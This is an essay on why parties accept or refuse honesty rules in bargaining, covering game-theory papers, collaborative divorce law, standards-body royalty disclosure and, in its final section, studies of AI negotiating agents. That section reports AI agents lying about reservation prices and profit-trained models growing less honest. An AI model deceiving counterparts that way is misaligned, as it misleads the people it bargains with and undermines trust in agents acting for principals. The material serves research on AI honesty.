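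Lawsuits can work the same way. A plaintiff knows how much damage she suffered, a defendant knows how much he is to blame, and someone proposes a settlement. If the defendant refuses, the plaintiff must decide whether a trial is worth the cost. Defendants who are least to blame gain least from settling, so a refusal suggests that the plaintiff wouldn't win much, and she becomes more likely to drop the case. As long as defendants who are more to blame still prefer to settle, this leads those who are least to blame to refuse settlements they would otherwise have accepted.

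In both examples, the party that refuses has a good alternative to the agreement, and the other side backs off when it learns this. These parties refuse partly to reveal their strength, so "strong parties prefer concealment" is misleading here too.

Cramton and Palfrey's third case, arbitration, has the opposite result. A buyer and a seller are negotiating a price, and if either refuses the proposed rule, the two can agree to go to an arbitrator, who investigates both values at some cost and splits any gain equally. A seller with a high cost gains least from the proposed rule, so a refusal suggests that the seller's cost is high. This makes the buyer less willing to pay for arbitration, because there would be little gain to split.

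Suppose arbitration costs each side $5,000 and the buyer values the machine at $60,000. If the seller's cost could be anything from $0 to $100,000, the buyer expects his half of the gain to average $9,000, so he agrees to arbitration. If her refusal convinces him that her cost is above $50,000, he expects only $500 and declines. Knowing this, she has less reason to refuse and may accept terms she would have rejected if the buyer had learned nothing from her vote.

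How easily the same two firms agree can also depend on the proposal. In another of Cramton and Palfrey's examples, the cartel firms vote on a small minimum quantity that each must produce if it produces anything. High-cost firms would have produced less than the minimum, so the rule hurts them, and they would vote no if doing so revealed nothing about their costs. But a no vote suggests high costs, and a rival who draws that conclusion will produce more. This removes the profit from voting no, so firms of every cost type vote yes.

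### Why refusing can backfire in the machine sale

In the machine sale, as in the arbitration case, refusing hurts the party who refuses. Suppose a platform proposes enforced honesty with an equal split, and the owners will make sealed offers if either says no. A buyer's refusal suggests to the seller that his value is above 0.854, or about $85,400, and that he therefore has a lot to gain from the sale.

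In one equilibrium of the new sealed-offer game, the buyer bids as before, so the seller can expect a bid of at least about $65,200 and has no reason to ask for less. A seller with no use for the machine, who would have asked an unknown buyer for $25,000, asks this one for $65,200.

| Buyer's value | Enforced honesty, equal split | Sealed offers, if refusing reveals nothing | Sealed offers, if refusing reveals a value above $85,400 |
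|---|---|---|---|
| $85,355 | $18,214 | $18,214 | $12,143 |
| $100,000 | $25,000 | $28,125 | $22,054 |

Even the buyer with the highest value now does better by signing. No group of high-value buyers, whatever its size, would all refuse. Suppose the seller believes that everyone above some value x refuses, and they play the same kind of equilibrium. The buyer at x then expects (x − 1/4)²/3 from refusing and x²/4 from signing. The second is larger for every possible x, so the buyer at the bottom of any such group would rather sign.

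The same reasoning applies to sellers with very low costs, so the share of pairings in which somebody objects could fall from 27% to zero. Refusing the rule is much like staying silent when others can prove their values, except that signing commits the owner to full disclosure.

Whether informed principals can still agree on an honesty rule depends on why people refuse. Suppose the platform charges each side $1,000 to check its claims, whether or not they trade. Both owners would still sign on Monday. On Friday, if refusals revealed nothing, buyers below $20,000 would refuse because the fee was more than they expected to gain, and buyers above about $79,200 because they preferred to bluff. The two groups are almost equally large, so the seller could no longer assume that a refusal meant a high value, and high-value buyers could refuse with much less risk of revealing theirs. A platform that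 wants late signatures should therefore charge only when a sale goes through, or pay for the checks itself.

The seller also has to notice the refusal and understand it. A buyer who never opened the platform's email, or whose lawyers reject all unfamiliar contracts, looks the same as one who is hiding a high value. The more buyers refuse for such reasons, the less a refusal hurts the buyer. The result also depends on how the owners bargain after a refusal. They might settle on a fixed price of $50,000, which wouldn't rise because the buyer refused, although he would have had no reason to prefer that price to the rule.

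### Rules that some types are meant to refuse

Cramton and Palfrey look for rules that everybody will accept. Celik and Peters (2011) show in *Equilibrium Rejection of a Mechanism* that some outcomes are possible only if certain types reject the rule.

In their example, two firms again choose quantities, and the price is 1 minus total output. Everyone knows that firm 1's unit cost is 0.7. Firm 2's cost is either 0.65 or 1, with equal odds, and only firm 2 knows which. At a cost of 1, it can't produce profitably. If the firms compete without an agreement, firm 1 expects to earn about 0.014745.

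Now suppose a third party offers a cartel agreement that firm 2 will accept only if its cost is low. Firm 1 must vote before it sees firm 2's vote, but it knows that if it refuses, it will learn firm 2's cost from that vote before the firms compete. Firm 1 would then earn 0.0225 against a high-cost rival and about 0.0069 against a low-cost one, for an average of 0.014722.

So firm 1 expects to earn slightly less by competing when it is better informed, because firm 2 knows that it is better informed. A low-cost firm 2 produces more once it knows that firm 1 has recognized its low costs. Anticipating this, firm 1 is willing to accept an agreement that it would otherwise have rejected. Under that agreement, a low-cost firm 2 produces the monopoly quantity and pays firm 1 what firm 1 would have earned by competing. A high-cost firm 2 refuses the agreement, and firm 1 has the market to itself.

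This arrangement gives the two firms the highest possible joint profit, and firm 1 gets a smaller share than under any agreement that both types of firm 2 would accept. In this example, firm 1's prospects from competing fall by less than 0.2%, and even the most effective pattern of refusals would lower them by only about 0.4%. If firm 1 had started out at least 80% sure that firm 2 had low costs, refusals wouldn't have helped at all. Still, the example shows that a platform can't judge an honesty rule just by counting signatures, because a rule that many informed principals turn down may still work by changing what happens among those who refuse.

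### Threatening to release information

Balzer and Schneider (2022), in *Mechanism Design with Informational Punishment*, propose a way to get the same results while having everyone sign. Before the vote, each party deposits information about itself with someone who will publish part of it only if another party refuses. A litigant might give documents to her lawyer, with instructions to release some of them if the settlement fails. Balzer and Schneider call this informational punishment, because a party thinking of refusing must consider how the release would affect later bargaining.

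In Celik and Peters's example, firm 2 could tell its cost to its lawyer, who would publish it only if firm 1 refused the agreement. Firm 1 would then expect 0.014722 from refusing, as it did when firm 2's vote revealed the cost. Both types of firm 2 could sign, and the firms would get the same results as before.

Balzer and Schneider prove that any result achievable with some parties refusing is also achievable with full participation. Their proof also covers an informed party proposing the rule, since the stored information can replace whatever the other side would have learned from the proposal. But it rests on several assumptions:

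- The parties can't commit themselves to ignoring the published information. If firm 1 could credibly refuse to look, the threat would have no force.
- Whoever holds the information must be bound in advance to release it as instructed.
- The available rules must be flexible enough to reproduce what would happen without an agreement, and to apply different terms to different types.

The second assumption is probably the hardest to satisfy. Balzer and Schneider give the example of an established firm that knows which of two technologies customers want, and a newcomer that has to design a competing product. If the newcomer learned the answer, it would build nearly the same product, and competition would wipe out its profit. It would therefore sign an agreement if it believed the established firm would otherwise publish the answer. But if the newcomer refused, the established firm would rather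 keep the secret and let its competitor guess wrong. The newcomer can safely ignore a threat to publish unless someone else controls the release.

The problem is less serious when the party holding the secret would want it published. A low-cost firm 2 earns more once firm 1 knows its cost (about 0.0178 compared with 0.0131), and a high-cost firm 2 earns nothing either way, so neither type would have a reason to stop the lawyer. A subtler weakness is that the parties expect the information never to come out, so they neither gain nor lose by depositing the truth. A platform that relied on this threat would be wise to ask for documents.

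Everyone's participation also doesn't guarantee that everyone will be honest. When firm 2 reports a high cost, the agreement that both types sign only requires the firms to do what they would have done without it. Similarly, all principals could sign an honesty rule if it let those who object most go on bargaining as before.

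## What happened when people were offered such rules?

Divorcing couples in the United States, Canada and Britain can agree to an honesty rule, but few do. Under an arrangement called collaborative law, both spouses and both lawyers sign a participation agreement before talks begin. The spouses promise to disclose the facts that matter to the settlement, especially about their money, and to stay out of court. If either spouse sues anyway, both lawyers must withdraw, and each spouse has to pay a new lawyer to learn the case.

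The spouses sign the promise once they have decided to divorce. By then a husband knows whether he has an account his wife has never heard of, and roughly what he would give up to keep the house. A couple who wrote the same promise into a marriage contract would be agreeing to it before either knew who would have more to hide.

The withdrawal clause makes suing expensive whenever talks fail, whether or not anyone lied. Suppose a new lawyer would cost each spouse $10,000, and the wife discovers that her husband has left a $15,000 account off his list. Her half is worth $7,500, less than she would spend on suing, so her threat to leave isn't very credible.

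### Who signs a collaborative agreement

The International Academy of Collaborative Professionals (IACP, 2018), the field's professional body, surveyed divorced people and found that about 4% of respondents from a research firm's own data banks (43 of 1,001) had used collaborative law. *How Lawyers Resolve Family Law Disputes* (ABlawg, 2014) similarly reports that Canadian family lawyers resolved about as many cases through collaborative processes as at trial, and far more through ordinary negotiation.

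When only about one couple in 25 signs, people can refuse while revealing almost nothing, because most people with nothing to hide don't sign either.

Couples who do sign usually settle. *Statistics on Collaborative Divorce in Florida (1/31/2018 Update)* (Adam, 2018) reports that 86% of the 933 cases in IACP's *Practice Survey* (2010) ended in full agreement. IACP's *Recent Florida Collaborative Divorce Survey Data Provides Insights for Teams* gives a figure of about 85% for Florida between 2014 and 2024. In both surveys, professionals were describing their own cases. The main problem, though, is that most divorces settle anyway. The Canadian lawyers took few of their divorce cases to trial, so an 85% settlement rate is weak evidence that the honesty rule helped.

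The clients also seem unusually willing to cooperate. In a client survey described by Family Diplomacy, a Florida law firm, most had been married for at least 16 years and had tried couples counseling before turning to collaborative law. One lawyer in Department of Justice Canada's *The Emerging Phenomenon of Collaborative Family Law (CFL)* recalls two wealthy husbands who gave their wives roughly 60% and 65% of the assets because they wanted to. The lawyer thought ordinary negotiation would have prevented this, and may be right. But a husband who wants to give away 65% of his assets has little reason to hide any of them, and he may have chosen the process because he already felt generous.

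The lawyers were also self-selected. According to Resolution Systems Institute's summary of a group of studies, most took up collaborative work because they disliked litigation. The studies' findings conflicted on whether clients saved time or money. One study found that settlements resembled what litigation would have produced, except when the parties agreed to provide more than the law required.

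Promising disclosure is less of a sacrifice than it looks, because many courts already require divorcing spouses to disclose their finances. A husband who refuses to sign the participation agreement still can't lawfully conceal his account. The agreement matters mainly for subjects on which the law requires little disclosure, such as what each spouse really wants from the settlement, and lies about those are also the hardest to prove.

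Collaborative law shows that some people accept an honesty rule after learning their own position. It doesn't show whether more would have accepted one earlier, because the surveys cover people who chose the process when their divorce was already under way. Some of them also had a motive that is absent from the machine sale. Department of Justice Canada found that many clients felt the process had let them behave honorably toward their former spouse.

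### Hiring a lawyer who won't hide things

Before collaborative law became widespread, Gilson and Mnookin (1994) explained in *Disputing Through Agents* how a choice of lawyer could serve as a promise to be candid. They imagine two people, Able and Baker, in a lawsuit over how to divide $100. Each has some facts that help their case and some that hurt it. Each can disclose everything or hide the damaging facts. If one hides them, the other spends $15 to uncover some of them.

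| | Baker discloses | Baker hides |
|---|---|---|
| Able discloses | Able $50, Baker $50 | Able $15, Baker $70 |
| Able hides | Able $70, Baker $15 | Able $35, Baker $35 |

Able and Baker each do better by hiding, whatever the other does. They therefore end up with $35 each, although they would have gotten $50 each if both had disclosed.

The parties could sign a contract to disclose everything, but a judge would struggle to enforce it without knowing what was in their files. Gilson and Mnookin borrow a distinction between conduct the other side can observe and conduct somebody can prove in court. An experienced lawyer can often tell that the opposing lawyer is hiding documents, even when she couldn't prove it to a judge. She can still warn her colleagues, which hurts the opposing lawyer's reputation.

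That makes a lawyer with a reputation for cooperation valuable. Each client names a lawyer at the start of the case. If Able hires a cooperative lawyer and Baker hires a fighter, Able can switch to a fighter at little cost because his lawyer has done little work. If both hire cooperative lawyers, each can expect $50. Switching later is expensive because the client would have to pay a new lawyer to learn the case. The lawyer stays cooperative because clients pay extra for that reputation, and he would lose the premium if caught hiding things.

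This is a human version of the agent both machine owners should want on Monday, one that will refuse an instruction to lie on Friday. Gilson and Mnookin describe how it can fail. A client who provides most of a lawyer's income can pressure him to give up his reputation, and two lawyers can quietly prolong a case to earn more from both clients. Reputations also spread less easily in a large profession. The number of American law firms with more than 50 lawyers rose from 38 in the late 1950s to 508 in 1985, so lawyers in big commercial cases met the same opponents less often. Gilson and Mnookin found that cooperation was more persistent among some elite family lawyers in California.

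Able and Baker also hire their lawyers after learning their own damaging facts. The arrangement works in this example because each of them gains from mutual disclosure whatever those facts are. Gilson and Mnookin also describe informed parties who would have refused such an arrangement. In New York in the 1970s, courts added no more than 6% annual interest to damages for the period before judgment, while market rates reached 21.5% at the end of 1980. At those rates, a company that owed $1 million could gain about $155,000 a year, before legal fees, by delaying payment. Such a company wanted both sides to fight, since a cooperative lawyer would have shortened the delay.

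In that case, timing could have mattered a great deal, because two firms that traded with each other could have agreed on cooperative litigation before a dispute and disagreed about it afterward. Before the dispute, they wouldn't have known which of them would end up owing the other money, so neither would have gained on average from cheap delay. The interest would only have moved money between them, and both would have had to pay lawyers.

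A rival account, *Lawyers as Agents of the Devil in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, treats hiring lawyers as the prisoner's dilemma itself, because each side hires one for fear of being the only party without one. Gilson and Mnookin, responding to an early version of the argument, point out that it concerns disputes in which people can represent themselves. Employers represented themselves in more than two-thirds of the arbitration cases behind the argument. If both sides had to announce early whether they would hire a lawyer, neither would need to hire one as a precaution. Both accounts can therefore be right, since whether lawyers start or stop an arms race might depend on the setting.

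### Letting clients choose the ethics code

A lawyer's reputation is an informal commitment. Peppet (2005), in *Lawyers' Bargaining Ethics, Contract, and Collaboration*, proposed a formal alternative in which lawyers would practice under different ethical codes instead of a single one. In negotiation, this could let a client who wanted to be believed hire a lawyer bound by a strict duty of honesty, which the other side would know about from the start.

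Unlike reputation, Peppet's proposal would give strangers something to rely on. A spouse who has never met the opposing lawyer could look up which code he practices under. But Gilson and Mnookin's distinction between observing misconduct and proving it is a problem for this plan too, because a disciplinary panel needs proof, and few lies are harder to prove than a false statement about the least a client would accept. An honest lawyer may also pass on a client's lie without knowing it. The proposal therefore protects better against lies about documents and money than against lies about reservation prices.

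Painter, in the *New York University Law Review*, suggested a narrower rule. If lawyers and auditors from the same firm serve the same client, the client should have to agree in advance that the lawyers will tell the auditors anything material to the audit. The timing matters because a company that signs at the start doesn't know everything its lawyers will find, while one asked after they had found an embarrassing liability would have good reason to refuse. But the client would have to consent to get a service it wants, so its signature wouldn't prove that it valued disclosure for its own sake. Painter also thought that mandatory standards would always be important, and that voluntary ones could make them more flexible.

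### Naming a royalty before the standard is fixed

Companies that write technical standards together have tried both mandatory and voluntary disclosure. A standard such as Wi-Fi lets products from different makers work together, but it may rely on a patent that one of the companies owns. If the owner waits until everyone has built products around the standard, it can demand a much higher royalty. Many standards bodies make patent owners promise "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory" terms, but companies regularly go to court over what that means. Under a stricter policy, owners must state the most they will charge before the members approve the standard.

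*An Empirical Study of the Effects of Ex Ante Licensing Disclosure Policies* (Contreras, 2011) compared three organizations that handled this differently. The VMEbus International Trade Association (VITA) makes standards for computers embedded in equipment such as aircraft. Twice in the mid-1990s, members revealed patents late in the standard-setting process and then asked for unexpectedly high royalties. In January 2007, VITA's members voted 35 to 2, with 12 abstentions, to require patent owners to disclose their maximum royalties. An owner who doesn't disclose its terms must license the patent for free, and one who does can later make them more generous but not stricter.

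Members of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which sets the Wi-Fi standards, proposed a similar duty in 2005. After receiving hundreds of written comments, the IEEE made disclosure optional. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's basic protocols, had no policy on royalties but let patent owners volunteer their terms. Contreras counted what owners disclosed between 2007 and 2010.

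| Organization | Disclosure of terms | Patent disclosures | With licensing terms | With a royalty above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VITA | required | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| IEEE | optional | 349 | 39 | 2 |
| IETF | allowed, no formal policy | 481 | 366 | 0 |

Patent owners at the IETF often volunteered their terms, and 283 of their disclosures promised a free license, but no owner who wanted payment said how much. The European telecommunications standards body ETSI adopted a voluntary disclosure policy in 2007, and four years later Contreras found no disclosures under it. The theory of voluntary disclosure correctly predicts that owners offering free licenses would say so. But it also implies that owners planning to charge a small royalty should have disclosed it to distinguish themselves from those planning to charge a large one, and hardly any did.

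The comparison suggests that requiring disclosure can bring out information that making it optional does not. The comparison is imperfect because VITA had only seven patent disclosures, served a different industry and warned patent owners that they would lose all their royalties if they stayed silent. But its members disclosed roughly as many patents per approved standard as members of the other two bodies, so the requirement didn't obviously lead owners to hide the patents themselves.

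A maximum royalty also reveals less than a reservation price, because the other side learns the most the owner will ask for but not the least the owner would accept. The value of a stated maximum depends on whether the owner has to stick to it. In 1994, National Semiconductor promised to license a networking technology to anyone for a flat $1,000, and the IEEE adopted the technology. Years later, Negotiated Data Solutions, which had acquired the patents, didn't want to honor that promise, and the dispute reached the US Federal Trade Commission. Negotiated Data Solutions afterward made one of the two disclosures to the IEEE of a royalty above zero.

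### What VITA's members knew when they voted

VITA's vote came earlier in the process than a spouse's signature on a participation agreement. The policy covered all future standards, so members could not know which standards would use their patents. This fits the claim that people accept honesty rules more easily before they know their position.

But companies know what kind of business they are in. There were only seven patent disclosures in four years, so most VITA members could probably expect to pay royalties more often than they collected them. A company in that position would favor compulsory disclosure however well informed it was. The lopsided vote may therefore have had more to do with the makeup of VITA's membership than with what members didn't know. Members had also seen what late demands could do to a standard, so many were voting from experience.

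Motorola voted no, left VITA and opposed its reaccreditation as a standards developer. It argued that the policy would discourage participation and lower the quality of standards, and it lost two appeals. The policy passed despite Motorola's objection because it needed only a majority. If it had needed everyone's agreement, as the honesty contracts for the machine sale did, it would have failed.

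Antitrust law also shaped the choice. *Proactive or Reactive?* describes the VITA and IEEE changes as responses to a concern about patent owners already in the global antitrust debate. Both organizations asked the US Department of Justice to review their policies before they took effect, and VITA banned members from negotiating royalties as a group. The department approved both policies, which removed a legal risk that might have kept cautious companies from voting yes but doesn't explain why VITA chose a duty and the IEEE chose an option.

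The duty's drawbacks seem to have been modest. Sixteen members left VITA in 2007, but an average of about 14 left each year between 2004 and 2010, and at least four of the 16 came back. VITA's executive director attributed every departure that year except Motorola's to causes other than the policy. The average time to approve a standard rose from 979 days in 2003–2006 to 1,298 days in 2007–2010. However, work on most of those later standards began before the policy did, and approval times also rose at the IETF. Contreras found no convincing evidence that the policy had slowed VITA.

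Of the VITA participants who answered Contreras's question about openness, 83% thought the policy had made standards development more open, and none thought it had made it less open. But Contreras surveyed only current participants, so the results leave out the views of a company that had left in protest. Layne-Farrar later interviewed VITA's executive director about why the policy had succeeded over its first ten years. He had conceived the policy, so he was not a neutral judge, but it had at least lasted that long.

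A group of mobile network operators tried a gentler method, in which each member of their consortium told a trusted third party what it would charge for its patents. The third party then gave the members a confidential report that combined the figures and left out the names. According to one account that Contreras cites, the combined charges for a standard came to 130% of the price of the equipment. One possible reason is that nobody could trace a high figure to the company that gave it, so members had much less reason to report a realistic price.

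### How an experiment could isolate timing

Neither the divorce figures nor the standards figures compare similar people who received the same offer at different times. Spouses who sign a participation agreement differ from those who don't, and VITA differs from the IEEE in size and industry as well as policy. An experiment could remove these differences by randomly assigning people to vote before or after they learn their values.

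In *Does Disputing Through Agents Enhance Cooperation?*, Croson and Mnookin (1997) ran a laboratory experiment based on Gilson and Mnookin's idea to test whether choosing an agent helps people cooperate. Experiments on voluntary disclosure, such as those with blind bidding, let subjects decide what to reveal under a fixed rule. Neither kind tests whether people would vote for an honesty rule before they know their own values and against it afterward.

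The machine sale would make a suitable test. Each buyer and seller would vote on enforced honesty with an equal split, and if either voted no, the pair would make sealed offers instead. Half the pairs would vote before drawing their values and half afterward, and neither group would pay a fee. In theory, everyone in the early group should vote yes. In the late group, about 15% of buyers and 15% of sellers should vote no, unless they expect a refusal to reveal something about their values.

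A second version could have the computer block the rule at random in half the rounds, without telling subjects whether the computer or the other player had blocked it. Buyers with high values could then vote no with less risk of revealing that their values were high. If more of them voted no, it would suggest that they had supported the rule for fear of what a refusal would reveal. If they voted yes just as often, their support would more likely come from a preference for honesty or from not having worked out how much they could gain by bluffing.

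## How do AI agents treat private information when they bargain?

AI agents often mislead each other about what a deal is worth to their principals, but they gain little from it unless someone trains them to seek profit. The tests below show how AI agents bargain under the status quo, and none of them let principals vote on an honesty rule. If many worthwhile deals fail, both sides have a reason to want a rule before they know their own values, but some principals have a reason to refuse it afterward if agents do better by hiding what they know.

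### Agents mislead, but the side that knows less does better

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had AI agents haggle over groceries such as rice and bananas. Both agents in a pair used the same model, and each of five models played 320 trials. In each of up to six rounds, the buyer and seller simultaneously sent a message and a price. Once the bid reached the ask, they traded at the price halfway between the two, as in the sealed-offer game. In some trials both agents knew both values, in some only one agent did, and in the rest each knew only its own value and the range of the other's.

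Another model, GPT-5.2, read each conversation alongside the true values and scored the agents' honesty. A score of 0 meant an outright lie about the reservation price, 1 meant a misleading claim that was technically true, and 2 meant the agent withheld unfavorable information without misleading anyone. When only one agent knew both values, its average score was between 1.0 and 1.3, whichever model it used. In a trial where each side knew only its own value, a seller using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 valued a loaf of bread at $1.32, told the buyer it couldn't go below $2.30, and sold the loaf for that price.

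That lie seems to have worked, but on average lying did not. The table shows the buyer's average share of the gain, counting failed deals as zero.

| Model | Each knows only its own value | Only the seller knows both | Only the buyer knows both | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53% | 70% | 32% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 52% | 69% | 35% | 56% |
| GPT-5.2 | 49% | 66% | 37% | 53% |
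| GPT-5.5 | 44% | 59% | 33% | 50% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 40% | 58% | 35% | 56% |

When the seller learned the buyer's value and kept its own cost secret, the buyer's share rose by 15 to 18 percentage points. Sellers also did better when only their cost was revealed. In theory, the side whose information is revealed should do worse, because the informed side can push the price close to the other's limit. Miceli-Barone and colleagues explain that the uninformed agents opened with ambitious prices and the informed agents conceded toward those prices.

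So these agents had little reason, on average, to keep their principals' values secret on Friday. But a principal would be rash to publish his reservation price on this evidence. The exposed agent's instructions didn't mention that the other side knew its value, so it had no reason to bargain timidly. The shares are also averages over high-gain and low-gain types, and the theory implies that exposure hurts high-gain types most.

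The test can't measure how much parties would gain, before learning their own values, from sales that an honesty rule would rescue, because the buyer's value was always above the seller's cost and agents closed at least 97.5% of deals in every condition. The test also gives little evidence that a rule would save time. Talks in which both sides knew both values were at most 0.6 rounds shorter than talks in which each side knew only its own, and for two of the five models they were slightly longer. This weakens the hope, based on Liang and Xu's figures on delay, that agents would settle immediately once both sides knew the values.

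Full information raised the share of the gain that went to buyers using Qwen3.5-9B, from 40% when values were private to 56% when both sides knew everything. A principal who expected to sell through that model would therefore have had a reason to refuse enforced honesty, even before learning their own value.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues also compare the models' honesty with their average payoffs, which barely differ between models. That comparison can't show whether lying raises a model's payoff. Each model played against a copy of itself and nearly always reached a deal, so its average share had to be close to half however much it lied.

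### What training for profit changes

The same researchers then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, by rewarding it for the share of the gain it captured. Honesty was not part of the reward. They used two training methods and trained the buyer alone, the seller alone, or both.

Training the buyer moved the average price in its favor by about 45% of the available gain, in trials where only the buyer knew both values. Its honesty score fell by about 0.35 points on the five-step scale. Training the seller with one method moved the price in the seller's favor by 35% of the available gain, and the seller's honesty score fell by 0.44 points. With a second method, the price moved by 47% and the score fell by 0.72 points. The average price then ended up slightly above the buyer's value, so the untrained buyer lost money on a typical deal.

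The trained sellers also closed fewer deals, even though every possible deal was worthwhile. Their agreement rate fell by 13 percentage points with the first method and 28 with the second. When both sides came from the same trained model, they still achieved less of the possible joint gain than before. In trials where only the buyer knew both values, their joint gain fell from 90% of the maximum to 83% with the second method.

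These results are closer to the theory than the untrained agents' results. An agent trained for profit behaves more like the bluffing owners in the machine sale. If firms train their negotiators this way, the ex ante case for a rule gets stronger. The evidence so far comes from one small model that could not reason step by step before answering, and no trial included a rule against lying.

A ban on false statements also probably would not stop the behavior that the training produced. In one trial, a seller with a cost of $4.52 for a bag of salt opened at $7.00, with a message that only proposed looking for a fair price. The buyer paid $6.50, though it valued the bag at only $6.17. The opening price was not a false statement, but the judge still gave the seller 0 for honesty. The seller may have lied in the second round, but the honesty scores may also partly reflect hard bargaining.

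### How much does extra lying earn?

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent that lies more than its opponent gets a slightly larger share of the gain. The study matched 13 models against each other in exercises adapted from MBA negotiation courses. Without knowing which models they were reading, AI judges estimated how often each agent lied and scored the reputation its conduct deserved. Estimated lie rates ranged from 11% for xAI's Grok 4 to 40% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

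The researchers then looked at 3,270 completed deals that covered several issues, such as salary and start date. They tested whether the way the two agents split the gain in each deal was related to the difference between their lie rates and the difference between their reputation scores.

| Gap between the agents | Change in share for a gap of 1 | Size of a typical gap | Change in share for a typical gap |
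|---|---|---|---|
| Lie rate | +3.23 points | about 0.59 | +1.9 points |
| Reputation score | −22.79 points | about 0.08 | −1.8 points |

A "typical gap" here is one standard deviation, a common measure of how much a quantity varies. Dividing the last column by the second gives its size.

For gaps of typical size between two agents, the effects of lying and reputation are nearly equal in size. If the deal were worth $100,000 to the two sides together, the agent that lied more would get about $1,900 extra, and the agent with the better reputation would get about $1,800 less. The effect of reputation looks seven times as large as the effect of lying only because of the units. Each effect is stated for a gap of 1. The lie rate runs from 0 to 1, so a gap of 1 means that one agent's rate was 100% and the other's was zero. The models' average reputation scores all lay between about 0.56 and 0.65,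 so a gap of 1 in reputation is far larger than any real difference between them.

Neither figure measures the effect of an honesty rule. Nobody randomly assigned agents to lie, and an agent that bargains hard may lie more and win more without the lies causing the wins. A mutual rule would also stop both sides from lying, which would remove the gap. The figures can't show what would happen to the total gain, because the analysis covers only completed deals that benefited both sides, and in the machine sale the harm from bluffing comes from the deals it prevents.

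The analysis also leaves out negotiations over price alone, where agents generally lied more. Claude Sonnet 4.5's lie rate was 23% in exercises with several issues and 50% in those with only price to negotiate. For OpenAI's o4-mini-high, the rates were 6% and 47%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that claims about costs and outside offers are harder to check when there is nothing else to discuss. The machine sale is a negotiation over price alone.

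The models' averages are mildly reassuring for a principal deciding whether to let his agent lie, because they suggest that a fairly honest agent can negotiate well even against opponents who are free to lie. GPT-5 got the largest share, 58%, with a lie rate of 23%. Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro both got about 55%, although Gemini 3 Pro's lie rate was more than twice Grok 4.1 Fast's.

### Do agents waste less when they know more?

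Agents fall short of the maximum joint gain when they bargain over several issues with private preferences. In a job-offer exercise, Zhu and colleagues ran each model against itself 20 times. Among the deals that closed, the average joint gain ranged from 75% of the maximum for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 96% for GPT-5, while 23 pairs of business students averaged 87%. Better disclosure might close some of this gap, but so might better guesses about what the other side wants. When the researchers added software that tracked the opponent's likely preferences and planned each round, Claude Opus 4.5's average rose from 80% to 90%.

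Some of the value that AI agents lose when they bargain has little to do with secrecy. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026), two agents divided 100 units of each of two goods. One agent valued the first good twice as much as the second, and the other had the opposite preference. The best deal gives each agent all of its preferred good, and splitting both goods evenly achieves 75% of that deal's total value. Two small models from Meta's Llama family, talking freely, averaged 75% and 76% when they agreed. They may have defaulted to what looked fair.

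Erdogan and colleagues tested the effect of information by varying how much each agent knew about the other. Their experiment produced the bargaining and auction results described earlier, and it also included trade in two goods. Each agent held a stock of both goods and could exchange any quantities in up to eight messages. In one condition, an agent knew only its own values. In another it also knew which good the other agent preferred, and in a third it knew the other agent's exact values. Every model played 90 markets in each condition.

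| Model | Gain when agents know each other's ranking | Gain when they know exact values |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |

When the models learned more, those that had missed many gains found more of them, but those that had already found nearly all the gains lost some. GPT-6 Sol's results illustrate how the losses arise. Erdogan and colleagues counted counteroffers that raised the proposing agent's own gain but reduced the joint gain. In markets that gave the second agent the better chance to do this, GPT-6 Sol made 0.63 such counteroffers per negotiation when it knew the ranking and 1.50 when it knew exact values. The second agent's gain rose by 11.1% of the maximum joint gain, but the first agent's fell by 22.5%.

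A firm equally likely to be on either side of those markets would lose, on average, about 5.7% of the maximum joint gain if the parties disclosed exact values instead of rankings. Before it knows which side it will be on, the firm should therefore vote against a rule requiring exact values.

The effect of exact values changes when the trade is more complicated. With ten goods instead of two, exact values raised the gains of nine of the ten models, and GPT-5.1's rose from 63.8% to 80.4% of the maximum. The effect also depends on the trading partner. Exact values reduced the joint gain by 9.6 percentage points when GPT-5.1 traded with Gemini 3.7 Flash in markets that favored either agent, but increased it by 11 to 24 points when Claude Sonnet 5 traded with Grok 4.3.

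For bargaining over a single price, Erdogan and colleagues use a score that reflects both whether the parties reach a deal and how evenly they split the gain. An equal split scores 1, a split of 90% to 10% scores 0.36, and no deal scores 0. In six-message talks, seven models scored higher when they knew exact values than when they knew only that a profitable price existed. GPT-6 Sol, for example, scored 0.83 with exact values and 0.71 without them. GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.7 scored lower when they knew exact values.

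A lower score can still mean a better deal on Monday. With full information, Grok 4.7's score fell from 0.71 to 0.17, but its agents reached agreement every time instead of 80% of the time, so the joint gain went up. The score fell because whoever moved first usually took most of the gain. Two risk-neutral owners who didn't yet know which of them would move first would therefore have preferred full information. But in the auctions described earlier, full information reduced the total gain for several models.

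Most of these comparisons start from partial disclosure, so they are better evidence about how detailed an honesty rule should be than about whether to have one. In ordinary bluffing, agents don't even know for certain that a profitable price exists. Longer talks can also replace some disclosure. Raising the limit from two messages to twelve increased GPT-5.1's gains by 30.6 percentage points when each agent initially knew only its own values, and by 2.8 points when both knew everything.

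In one version of the experiment, a mediator received the exact values and proposed a trade for both agents to accept or reject. The results were close to the maximum, although agents negotiating directly in the same markets did better with rankings than with exact values. This supports a rule under which agents disclose to a mediator instead of to each other. But the experimenters supplied the values, so no agent could mislead the mediator, and the temptation to do so is the main problem on Friday.

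### Do truth-telling guarantees survive?

Some procedures make telling the truth each party's best choice, even though nobody checks what they say. Albayaydh and Zhao tested whether AI agents act on this. Three agents each submitted one sealed bid for an item worth 40, 65 or 90 to them. The highest bidder won but paid only the second-highest bid. An agent's bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays, so it can't do better than to bid what the item is worth to it.

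In 30 trials with each of the two Llama models, the agent that valued the item most always won. That agent bid exactly 90 in every trial with Llama 4 Scout but in only one with Llama 3.1 8B, where its bids ranged from 75 to 100. Albayaydh and Zhao conclude that a theoretical guarantee of truthfulness doesn't automatically hold for AI agents, and that the choice of model matters as much as the procedure.

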